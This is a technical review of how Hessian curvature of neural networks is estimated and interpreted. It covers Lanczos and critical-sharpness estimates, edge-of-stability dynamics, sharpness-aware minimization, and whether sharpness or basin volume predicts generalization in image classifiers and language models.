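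where σ² is the variance of the trace between single texts and S is the sum of the variances of all the Hessian's entries. The budget fixes mB, so the first term is the same however one divides it. The second term falls as m rises, which favours many products on small batches, down to the smallest batch that keeps the GPUs busy. Reusing one batch for all 1,000 probes would leave a variance of σ²/80. For Llama-1 7B, where a single evaluation by Klochkov and Liu had a standard deviation of 4.7 times the mean, 1,000 evaluations would give a standard error of 15%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 8,800.

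One random starting vector and about 20 steps are usually enough to estimate λ_max, so the remaining compute should go toward using more data, which reduces the batch bias. That bias tends to make the estimate too high. One extra Hessian-vector product, computed on new texts with the estimated top eigenvector, gives a second value that should be too low, so the two values should bracket the true sharpness.

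The amount of data needed to estimate an extreme eigenvalue depends on whether it is at the top or bottom of the spectrum. Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten separate batches at one checkpoint of a language model, using the preconditioned Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where P holds the numbers by which the Adam optimizer divides each parameter's update. The top eigenvectors and their eigenvalues were similar across batches. The bottom eigenvectors, which give the directions of strongest downward curvature, were almost perpendicular to one another, and their eigenvalues varied widely.

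To find the smallest eigenvalue of the full-data matrix A, Cai and colleagues repeatedly replace a vector x with x − s(A_B + cI)x, where s is a small step size and A_B is A computed on a new batch B each time. On average, x evolves as if every step used A itself. If A has an eigenvalue below −c, the component of x along the corresponding eigenvector grows; otherwise x stays bounded. They locate the eigenvalue by trying different values of c, each of which takes up to 50 or 100 matrix-vector products.

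After the warm-up phase of training, the negative eigenvalues found with the new method were generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one, λ_max. Meterez and colleagues had found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones after rescaling by Adam's step sizes, and bias from small samples may explain some of the difference. The new method could also miss some negative curvature. In 50 steps, a component with curvature −0.1λ_max grows at most about 120-fold, which is too little to detect if the starting vector barely overlaps with it. A component with curvature −λ_max would grow much faster and be hard to miss.

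A spectral density needs only one probe, since the error from random probing is already tiny. Two shorter runs on separate texts would be more informative than extra probes, because they would show how much the spectrum depends on the sample of text.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues avoid Hessian-vector products altogether. They take the update direction Δθ that the optimizer has already computed and find the critical learning rate, the smallest one at which the step would increase the loss:

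η_c = inf{η > 0 : L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ)}.

Critical sharpness is λ_c = 2/η_c. Finding it takes a line search with three stages:

1. Compute the loss after a step with a guessed learning rate, usually the previous estimate of η_c.
2. Keep doubling the learning rate if the loss fell, or halving it if the loss rose, until two successive values lie on either side of η_c.
3. Halve this interval about four times, until its ends differ by less than a sixteenth, and take the midpoint.

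In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the gradient is (−3, −3), so a gradient step moves both weights to 1 + 3η. The loss returns to its starting value of 4.5 when (1 + 3η)² = 7, which gives η_c = 0.549 and λ_c = 3.65. A search starting from η = 0.1 first places η_c between 0.4 and 0.8, then narrows that range to 0.525 to 0.55. The midpoint of the final range gives λ_c = 3.72, which is 2% too high.

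The line search takes five or six forward passes with a good initial guess. By the multiplication count above, six forward passes take as much compute as two gradients, or one Hessian-vector product by finite differences. Estimating λ_max with 20 Lanczos steps takes about 20 times as much. The line search also works with fused attention kernels because it needs no second derivatives.

### How it relates to λ_max

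If the loss is quadratic along the update, then

L(θ − ηΔθ) = L(θ) − ηΔθᵀg + ½η²ΔθᵀHΔθ.

When the curvature along the update is positive, the loss exceeds its starting value once η is greater than 2/λ_dir, where

λ_dir = ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg

is the directional sharpness. In gradient descent, Δθ is the gradient g. Writing g as a sum of eigenvectors of H with coefficients cᵢ gives

λ_dir = Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ² ≤ λ_max.

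Directional sharpness is therefore a weighted mean of the eigenvalues, and it equals λ_max only if the gradient lies entirely along the top eigenvectors. The same argument applies to the preconditioned Hessian for optimizers that rescale each parameter's update, but it holds only approximately for those that also use momentum, such as Adam.

This upper limit applies to λ_dir but not to λ_c, because real losses are not quadratic. At a = b = 1 in the two-weight network, the gradient lies along (1, 1), and the curvature in that direction, λ_dir, is −1. The quadratic approximation therefore predicts that the loss will fall however large the step. The actual λ_c is 3.65, which exceeds even the λ_max of 3. Close to the minimum, at a = b = 1.99, the approximation works well, and λ_c is 7.96 compared with a λ_max of 7.88.

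The measures also differ widely in practice. Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers and computed all three. When each training step used the full dataset, λ_max rose gradually from early in training, while λ_c and λ_dir stayed almost constant and then jumped. With smaller batches, all three rose gradually. In earlier work that they cite, the critical learning rate reached 40/λ_max, which makes λ_c as low as a twentieth of λ_max. A single value of λ_c is therefore a poor substitute for λ_max, but changes in λ_c during training can still be informative.

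The step length from another kind of line search has a similar limitation. In *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026), it followed λ_max in image networks over the course of training but did not capture small changes from one step to the next.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues described two regularities in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent. The first, progressive sharpening, is that λ_max tends to rise during training. The second, the edge of stability, is that λ_max stops rising once it reaches about 2/η and then oscillates around that value, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods.

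On a quadratic loss, training would diverge above this threshold, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the top eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_max, which is then below −1. In a network, the growing oscillations move the weights to regions of lower curvature, where the oscillations shrink.

Weight decay of strength γ lowers the threshold to 2/η − γ, usually a negligible change. Momentum has a much larger effect. Adam averages successive gradients, and when the weights oscillate, these gradients alternate in sign and largely cancel. Kalra and colleagues derive a threshold for the preconditioned Hessian of

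(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is the momentum parameter. At the common setting of 0.9, the last factor is 19, so the threshold is about 38/η.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that progressive sharpening occurs only if sharpness would settle above its initial level and the learning rate allows it to rise. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) finds that the effect is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches.

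Kalra and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter language model with a learning rate that rose during warm-up, stayed constant and then fell. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed near the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same course at a somewhat lower level, as one would expect from a weighted mean.

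They then measured critical sharpness at published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose throughout both stages. The learning rate was falling for almost all of that time, so the threshold was rising too. The measurements are consistent with sharpness following the threshold, but they can't show whether sharpness would have risen at a constant learning rate.

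It is also unclear whether the 7-billion-parameter model was at the edge of stability, and the direction of the trend in λ_c is more trustworthy than its values. Kalra and colleagues used batches 60 times smaller than those in the original training, which changes the threshold. They also lacked Adam's internal averages, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights held fixed, then averaged λ_c over the next 100.

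### Agreement between independent measures

Each of these measurements could be misleading by itself. The batch bias can grow when the learning rate falls, so Lanczos on small batches could show sharpening even if the full-data Hessian did not change. Preconditioned sharpness can also rise because gradients shrink. If every gradient halves, Adam's P eventually halves too, and the preconditioned Hessian doubles while H stays the same.

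Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added random Gaussian noise to a model's weights and measured how much its predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small noise of variance σ² per weight, the expected divergence is ½σ² tr G, so it reflects average curvature. This measure does not depend on the optimizer, and because it is an average over texts, small samples do not bias it upwards. It is less directly linked to λ_max, though Rofin and colleagues checked that it reflected true sharpness in a 14-million-parameter model.

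Rofin and colleagues found that the measure rose during training in all five language models they tested. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for a long period, the measure stayed flat during that period and rose steeply when the learning rate began to fall. This suggests that the rise comes from the falling learning rate and not simply from more training, although Rofin and colleagues say they have not proved causation.

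Cai and colleagues tested the edge of stability in another way. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation on each batch and added a penalty to cancel the negative curvature. They then simulated 25 to 50 training steps at a range of learning rates and recorded the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. They did this for more than 3,000 checkpoints from models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At many of them, the lowest diverging rate was close to the learning rate in use.

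There were exceptions. With small batches, the simulated weights stayed bounded at every learning rate tested, and after a large enough cut in the learning rate, training did not return to the edge. At one excessively high learning rate, training continued at about ten times the estimated limit, but the final loss was worse.

Cai and colleagues also had to remove texts containing rare tokens. Adam's preconditioner P is very small for the weights of tokens that seldom appeared in training, so a single occurrence of one can dominate the top eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian. Without this step, the measured curvature may be that of a few rare tokens.

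Two claims about training dynamics still hold despite the errors in these methods. Curvature rises when the learning rate falls, and many training runs operate near the limit of stability. The errors have different causes, so they are unlikely to all produce the same pattern at the same point in training. The claims also concern changes and thresholds, so an estimate that was always 30% too low would still show the rise in curvature.

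These results may not carry over unchanged to other optimizers. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of Muon, which replaces each matrix of gradients with a nearly orthogonal matrix. In models with up to a billion parameters, a generalized form of sharpness still levelled off, but the point at which a step stops reducing the loss no longer coincided with the threshold for that sharpness. Critical sharpness measures that point, so with Muon it would not be a stand-in for the sharpness threshold.

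### How far fine-tuning can move

Critical sharpness can also compare two tasks. Kalra and colleagues define the relative critical learning rate as the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from one loss, L₂, increases another loss, L₁. Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by this learning rate. If L₂ is the fine-tuning loss and L₁ the pre-training loss, a higher relative critical sharpness means that a smaller fine-tuning step is enough to make the model worse at its original task.

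They tested this on OLMo-2 7B with mixtures of mathematical text and the original web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness for the web text was about ten times that for the other tasks, so even small steps increased the web-text loss. Adding web text lowered this sharpness, but when the mixture was almost entirely web text, the mathematical and general-knowledge tasks became the most sensitive. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allowed the largest learning rate without harming any of the tasks.

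To check this, Kalra and colleagues trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved most with little web text and learning rates above the relative critical value. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up best below that value. The best compromise was 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model and two benchmarks. For the mix that OLMo-2's developers used, the method suggests 60% web text instead of 47%, but Kalra and colleagues did not test this prediction.

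Despite its name, relative critical sharpness does not measure only curvature. Its quadratic approximation is

Δθ₂ᵀH₁Δθ₂ / Δθ₂ᵀg₁,

where Δθ₂ is the fine-tuning update and g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of the pre-training loss. The ratio can be large because the pre-training loss curves steeply, or because the fine-tuning update hardly reduces that loss to begin with. If the update points uphill, even a tiny step increases the pre-training loss, and the relative critical learning rate is zero. Adding web text to the mixture makes the update point further downhill, so it could lower relative sharpness with no change in H₁. Computing Δθ₂ᵀg₁ separately, which takes one gradient of the pre-training loss, would show how much of the effect comes from curvature. The measure also covers a single step in one direction, so it cannot give the volume of a basin or guarantee that thousands of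 small steps will stay inside it.

Fine-tuning experiments by Rofin and colleagues support the broader idea that sharper models tolerate only smaller steps. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at several learning rates. At the same training loss, higher learning rates did more damage to scores on six general tasks. They also used a fixed learning rate to fine-tune checkpoints from different stages of pre-training. In SmolLM3, the damage increased suddenly at the point where the pre-training learning rate had begun to fall and the noise-based measure had begun to rise.

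## Does measured sharpness predict generalization?

Curvature estimates are accurate enough to follow a training run. Many researchers also treat low sharpness at the end of training as a sign that a network will do well on data it has not seen. The evidence supports this for some groups of small, similar image classifiers, but not for transformers. Errors in the estimates could hide a relationship between sharpness and generalization among nearly identical models, but they are far too small to explain the clearest cases where sharpness fails to predict generalization.

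### The flat-minimum argument

In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called a minimum flat if it lies in a large region of weights that all give similarly low error. They reasoned that flatter solutions are less complex and so, by Occam's razor, should generalize better, according to Wang and Roberts's summary in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?* (2024).

Flatness reduces complexity because the weights need less precision. Moving a distance d from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λd². If we accept an increase of ε, we need to specify the position along that direction only to within √(2ε/λ). Quadrupling the curvature halves this margin, which requires one more binary digit. A network with many flat directions can therefore be described in fewer bits, which leaves fewer bits for memorizing accidental patterns in the training data.

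Another version of the argument treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1 along some direction, the test loss at the trained weights rises by 0.04 when the curvature in that direction is 8 and by 2 when it is 400.

Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016, when they found that training with large batches gave sharper minima and worse test performance. They measured sharpness as the largest increase in loss within a small neighbourhood of the weights. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) note in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that this measure is a rescaled λ_max at a minimum where the loss is close to quadratic.

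### Rescaling a ReLU network

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that λ_max depends on more than the function a network computes, as the two-weight network showed. With a ReLU unit between the two weights, that network's output on input x is b·max(0, ax). Multiplying a by a positive number α and dividing b by α doesn't change the output for any x, because max(0, αax) = α·max(0, ax).

With the training example from before (input 1, target 4), any positive a and b with ab = 4 give zero loss. At these points, the Hessian has rows (b², 4) and (4, a²), and its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. At a = b = 2, the sharpness is 8. Rescaling by α = 10 gives a = 20 and b = 0.2, where the sharpness is 400.04, and rescaling by α = 100 raises it to about 40,000. All three networks produce the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well.

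High sharpness therefore does not imply poor generalization. But Kaur and colleagues point out that ordinary training would probably never reach such lopsided weights, so λ_max might still predict generalization among the networks that training produces.

A better definition of sharpness can also remove the problem. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its size. For small movements, this amounts to multiplying the entry Hⱼₖ by |θⱼ||θₖ|. In the example, all four entries become 16 whatever α is, so the largest eigenvalue is always 32. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main rescalings possible in residual networks leave adaptive sharpness unchanged, and that those in vision transformers leave it almost unchanged.

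Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Doubling all the outputs leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the prediction more confident. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. This curvature falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a network can become flatter just by becoming more confident. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured sharpness both with the raw outputs and with each example's outputs divided by their standard deviation.

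### Tests on image classifiers

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Of the more than 40 measures they compared, those based on sharpness were among the best predictors of generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that the test's averages could hide failures, because a measure can do well across many comparisons and still fail whenever one particular setting changes.

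Kaur and colleagues looked for such failures by changing a few settings at a time. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly, and averaged the results over five random seeds. With batches of 100 images, higher learning rates lowered λ_max and raised test accuracy, as the flat-minimum argument predicts. With batches of 5,000, higher learning rates still lowered λ_max, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving. In several cases, a small-batch network was much more accurate than a large-batch network with a similar λ_max.

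Other changes also separated the two quantities:

- Raising the batch size and learning rate together, with their ratio fixed, lowered λ_max and left accuracy about the same.
- Very strong dropout lowered both λ_max and accuracy.
- In large-batch training at high learning rates, batch normalization improved accuracy without consistently lowering λ_max.

The learning rate accounts for much of this pattern. Kalra and colleagues stress that λ_max governs whether training is locally stable, so a higher learning rate lowers λ_max. A higher learning rate does not always improve accuracy, and lower sharpness accompanies higher accuracy only when it does. Wang and Roberts found that high learning rates improved generalization only above the stability threshold, and that the rotation of the top eigenvectors during training sometimes predicted generalization better than sharpness did.

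### Tests on transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared models within groups that shared an architecture and a training set. They measured the association between adaptive sharpness and test error with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It equals the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A τ near 1 would support the flat-minimum argument.

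| Group | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, for classifying ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a language task | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how outputs are scaled |
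| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 with raw outputs |

These groups contained large differences in generalization for sharpness to predict. Test error among the ImageNet transformers ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The BERT models differed only in their random seeds, yet their error rates on one set of trick questions ranged from 45% to 95%.

To test whether the other models had simply been too far from a minimum, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), sharpness correlated strongly with test error. The correlation broke down when they pooled ResNets with different augmentation. Many of the transformers had the same test error even though their sharpness differed tenfold.

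Here too, sharpness mostly followed the learning rate. Fine-tuning CLIP with a low learning rate leaves the model relatively sharp, but it also preserves features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset. Those features help on unusual images, which explains how flatter models could do consistently worse.

A simple model shows why no single definition of sharpness can predict generalization on every problem. Suppose a network computes Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, where each βᵢ is a product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is Σ|βᵢ| and its worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. For β = (3, 0, 0, 0) these are 3 and 3, and for β = (1, 1, 1, 1) they are 4 and 1, so the first network is flatter by the average-case measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which network generalizes better depends on whether the true relationship involves one input or all four.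 Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem where few inputs mattered, and the average-case measure reached a τ of about 0.8, while even a perfect estimate of the worst-case measure would have done worse.

### Could measurement error hide a strong correlation?

Random error weakens any correlation. Let x be a model's true sharpness, e the measurement error and t the test error. If e is unrelated to x and t, it leaves the covariance of sharpness with t unchanged but raises the variance of measured sharpness from Var(x) to Var(x) + Var(e). The correlation therefore shrinks to

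r_measured = r_true × √(Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))).

The effect depends on how much true sharpness varies across the models, which the table gives as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Spread between models | Measurement error | Share of the correlation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 89% |
| 10% | 10% | 71% |
| 5% | 10% | 45% |

The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r. For normally distributed data, Kendall's rank correlation is τ = (2/π) arcsin r, so a weak τ shrinks by about the same factor as r and a strong τ shrinks by more. With a 50% spread and 10% error, a perfect τ of 1 would fall to 0.87.

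Measurement error is a poor explanation for the correlation of −0.68 in the CIFAR-10 transformers. If their sharpness values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of ten, a 10% error weakens the correlation by only about 1%. Random error also pulls correlations towards zero, so it cannot turn a positive one into −0.68.

The large-batch networks of Kaur and colleagues also differed widely in sharpness, because λ_max stayed close to 2/η as they varied the learning rate η. That agreement checks the measurements, since 2/η comes from stability theory and does not depend on how one estimates eigenvalues.

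The BERT result is harder to judge, because models that differ only in their seeds may have similar sharpness. Even so, reducing a true τ of 0.5 to 0.04 would take errors about 11 times as large as the real differences between models. Chance also matters, because τ has a standard deviation of about 0.10 for 50 unrelated pairs of values, so a true value of 0.2 could easily appear as 0.04. Measuring every model twice, on separate training examples, would show how large the measurement error is, because the correlation between the two sets of measurements estimates Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e)), the share of the variance that comes from real differences between models.

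Kaur and colleagues computed λ_max on a subset of the training data, which tends to make it too high. Unlike random error, a bias that makes every value 30% too high does not change the ranking of the models, so τ stays the same.

However, the bias may differ between models. Two networks with true sharpness 100 and 110 and noise levels s of 50 and 20 would have batch sharpness 125 and 114 under the formula of Granziol and colleagues, so their order would reverse. If networks that generalize badly also vary more from example to example, batch sharpness could correlate with test error even when the true sharpness does not.

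Andriushchenko and colleagues used gradient ascent, not random probes, to search for the worst change in the weights. They did this on groups of 256 training examples and averaged the results. They set out to measure sharpness on small groups, so the excess over the full-data value is part of the definition, not an error. Gradient ascent can stop short of the true maximum and underestimate sharpness, but they found that 20 steps were usually enough.

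### The shape of the spectrum

Some researchers have tried to predict generalization from the whole pattern of eigenvalues. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) computed the 6,000 largest Hessian eigenvalues of LeNet, a small image classifier. After training, the k-th largest eigenvalue was close to λ₁/k^q, with q near 1. Untrained networks did not follow this power law. Xie and colleagues suggest that a lower q indicates a flatter minimum and better test performance.

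The law was fitted to roughly the 1,000 largest eigenvalues, partly because estimates of near-zero eigenvalues are so inaccurate. The poor resolution of Lanczos near zero should therefore have little effect on the fit. On four image datasets, the fitted exponent q was between 1.01 and 1.10, and the reported uncertainties correspond to a standard error of about 0.03 for each value. If models trained on the same data differ by only a few hundredths, one fit per model cannot rank them reliably.

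Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) extended this work to language models in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*. They report that the power-law structure predicts generalization during training, and that the usual sharpness measures, which often work for convolutional networks, become "nearly useless". In another version of the abstract, they say more cautiously that the prediction often works "in some occasions".

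The negative finding about ordinary sharpness agrees with the transformer results above. The positive finding is about prediction during training, which is an easier test than choosing between finished models. Validation loss usually falls as training proceeds, so any quantity that changes steadily, including the step count, will correlate with it. To be useful, the power-law fit would have to predict something that the step count and training loss do not.

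Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly the curvature is spread. They divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace, which gives shares pᵢ that sum to 1. Rényi sharpness of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α.

Rényi sharpness is high when a few directions hold most of the curvature. Rescaling a ReLU layer multiplies all the layer's eigenvalues by the same number, so each eigenvalue's share of the total stays the same. At α = 2, Rényi sharpness equals 2 log κ, where κ is the ratio ‖H‖_F/tr H that controls the random error of a trace estimate. The sharpest networks by this measure therefore have the traces that are hardest to estimate.

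Zhang and colleagues estimate the sums with stochastic Lanczos quadrature and take the absolute value of any negative eigenvalue. As printed, their algorithm omits factors for the number of parameters and the number of probes. The omission adds the same constant to every network of the same size, so it cannot affect a rank correlation among them. The choice of α matters more. They recommend 0.5 for some layers and 1.5 for others, and at 0.5 the estimate depends heavily on small eigenvalues, which Lanczos resolves worst.

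In tests on ResNets and a vision transformer, Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with generalization than older measures did. But the plots use the α with the highest correlation for each case, which favours Rényi sharpness. If someone tried 20 independent measures unrelated to generalization on 30 models, the best τ would average about 0.24 by chance. The different values of α are not independent, so the effect of selection here is probably smaller, and selection alone could not produce a very strong correlation.

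The test design was also favourable. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay on small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found strong correlations under similar conditions, among ResNets with the same augmentation, but these did not hold in the pooled data. Zhang and colleagues also predicted the gap between test and training loss rather than test error, and a model can have a small gap because it fits both sets badly. These tests don't show whether Rényi sharpness would rank large language models correctly.

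### Training networks to be flatter

Correlations cannot show whether flatness causes good generalization, so it helps to change the sharpness directly. In 2020, Foret and colleagues introduced a way to do this called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill along the gradient g, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. That gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, so SAM adds a Hessian-vector product to every update by computing one extra gradient.

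SAM often improves image classifiers. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.5% to 83.6%. Penalizing an approximation of Rényi sharpness gave 83.7%, a gain over SAM within the standard errors. On TinyImageNet, the gain over SAM was larger, from 60.7% to 63.3%. But Kaur and colleagues found that SAM's benefit depends on batch size. With small batches, a stronger SAM penalty lowered λ_max and improved accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it still lowered λ_max, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

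Language models are a clearer counterexample. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and split SAM's extra term Hg into Gg, from the Gauss-Newton matrix, and Rg, from the residual. The two parts were of similar size for most of training in vision transformers, but Gg was far larger in language models.

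That matters because a model can shrink G by becoming overconfident, whether or not its predictions are right. Singh and colleagues therefore designed Functional-SAM, which keeps the part of the update that comes from R. They also tried preconditioning, which scales the uphill step using Adam's running statistics. The table gives their results for a 23.9-million-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

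| Method | Validation loss | λ_max | tr H |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a standard optimizer | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM cut λ_max to about a quarter and raised the loss by 0.02. Singh and colleagues put the variation in loss between seeds in about the fourth decimal place, so the increase is too large to be seed noise. An error in λ_max is very unlikely to be large enough to reverse a fourfold difference. Among the three SAM variants, lower λ_max went with higher loss.

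The trace matches the loss better, except for AdamW. The order of SAM and preconditioned SAM depends on a difference of only 4% in the trace. The standard error of one Gaussian probe could be as high as 4% for SAM and 6% for preconditioned SAM, by the bound for matrices without negative eigenvalues. Even with ten independent probes per model, the difference could be less than two standard errors from zero. Four models are also too few to establish a correlation.

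Preconditioned Functional-SAM also beat AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, with a loss of 2.61 versus 2.63. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, so the sharpness-aware run used twice as many gradient computations. No text appeared twice in these runs, so the training and validation losses are almost the same quantity. The lower loss may therefore reflect faster learning and be weak evidence about the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data.

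### A bound that depends on the smallest eigenvalues

A 2025 generalization bound also relies on describing a network in few bits. It applies to compute-optimal language models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound limits how far a model's expected loss on new tokens can exceed its loss on the training tokens. It is tighter when the weights can be stored in few bits without raising the loss much.

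At 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the weights take 0.2 bits per training token, regardless of model size. Larger models therefore get a better bound only if other terms shrink, such as the variability of the loss and the increase in loss from rounding the weights to a few bits. The argument uses the Hessian to explain why rounding harms larger models less.

Rounding every weight separately to a grid with spacing Δ gives errors of variance Δ²/12, so it raises the loss by about (Δ²/24) tr H. Rounding the weights in sequence, and choosing each one to offset the effect of earlier errors, can raise the loss less. The increase then depends on (tr H^(1/2))²/N instead of tr H, where tr H^(1/2) is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is 100 and 99 others are zero, tr H is 100 but (tr H^(1/2))²/N is 1.

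Taking square roots greatly increases the share of the sum that comes from small eigenvalues. In a matrix loosely modelled on Mistral 7B, with a million eigenvalues of 0.5 and 7 billion of 10⁻⁵, the small ones contribute 70,000 of the trace of 570,000, or 12%. But they contribute 22 million to tr H^(1/2), compared with 0.7 million from the larger ones. Setting the small eigenvalues to zero would divide tr H^(1/2) by about 32 and its square by about 1,000.

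Lanczos quadrature cannot distinguish these cases in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding can shift Mistral's Ritz values by roughly 0.0006. Granziol's two runs on the 70-billion-parameter model both gave central values compatible with zero, but their estimates of tr H^(1/2) differ by a factor of about 115, and the squares of those estimates differ by a factor of about 13,000.

In exact arithmetic, with no negative eigenvalues, too few Lanczos steps make the estimate of tr H^(1/2) too high on average. A single step replaces nearly all the eigenvalues with their mean and gives about √(N · tr H), the largest value tr H^(1/2) can have for a given tr H. For Mistral, this is 63 million. Further steps lower the estimate towards the true value. An estimate that is too high overstates the damage from rounding, so an upper limit on that damage would remain valid.

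Negative eigenvalues remove this protection, because their square roots are not real numbers. They can be set to zero or replaced by their absolute values. If the positive and negative eigenvalues have similar magnitudes, as in the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and colleagues measured, using absolute values makes tr H^(1/2) about twice as large as setting the negative ones to zero, and its square about four times as large. Neither choice gives the H in the rounding argument, which assumes that no eigenvalue is negative. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix avoids negative eigenvalues but ignores the curvature in R.

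The bound does not need this estimate, because one can round the weights, run the model and measure how much its loss rises. The claim that larger compute-optimal models have smaller guaranteed gaps can therefore hold despite large errors in the estimated spectrum. The claim about why rounding gets easier with scale is less secure. An error that multiplies every model's estimate by the same factor does not change the trend with model size, but the estimate's rounding error and resolution vary with λ_max and N. If (tr H^(1/2))² were overestimated ten times as much at 10 billion parameters as at 100 million, the fitted exponent for model size would be off by 0.5. Repeating the estimates for the smaller models in 64-bit arithmetic, with several numbers of Lanczos steps, would show whether the trend holds.

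## Can curvature estimates measure the size and shape of a basin?

The flat-minimum argument is about the size of a basin, the low-loss region around a trained model. The trace and λ_max are poor measures of this size, because a basin's volume depends mostly on the many eigenvalues that are too small to resolve. Researchers have tried to measure basins more directly, either by using random noise to move the weights within them or by stepping outwards until the loss rises.

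### The volume of a quadratic basin

Near a minimum, a step with components dᵢ along the eigenvectors of H raises the loss by ½Σλᵢdᵢ². If all the eigenvalues are positive, the steps that raise it by at most ε fill an ellipsoid, which extends √(2ε/λᵢ) from the centre along eigenvector i. Its volume V is the product of these lengths times c_N, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions, so

log V = log c_N + (N/2) log(2ε) − ½ Σ log λᵢ.

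Only the last term depends on the curvature. Dividing any eigenvalue by 100 adds 2.3 to log V, whether it falls from 1,000 to 10 or from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Nearly all the eigenvalues of a large network are tiny, so they determine the sum.

Suppose a million eigenvalues fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ while the rest, including λ_max, stay the same. The trace falls by 0.99, but the basin becomes ten times as long in a million directions, so its volume grows by a factor of 10^1,000,000 and log V rises by 2.3 million. In Mistral 7B, a trace estimate with a 1% error could not detect this change, and neither could Lanczos, because these eigenvalues are smaller than its rounding error. Doubling Mistral's λ_max would lower log V by only 0.35.

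The trace sets a lower limit on the volume of a quadratic basin. For a given trace, Σ log λᵢ is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the basin is at least as large as one with curvature tr H/N in every direction. The trace sets no upper limit, because shrinking the smallest eigenvalues can enlarge the basin indefinitely with almost no effect on the trace. λ_max gives the basin's narrowest width, and the trace gives the average increase in loss from random noise in the weights. Neither shows how far fine-tuning can go, because that depends on the direction it takes. Relative critical sharpness also depends on that direction.

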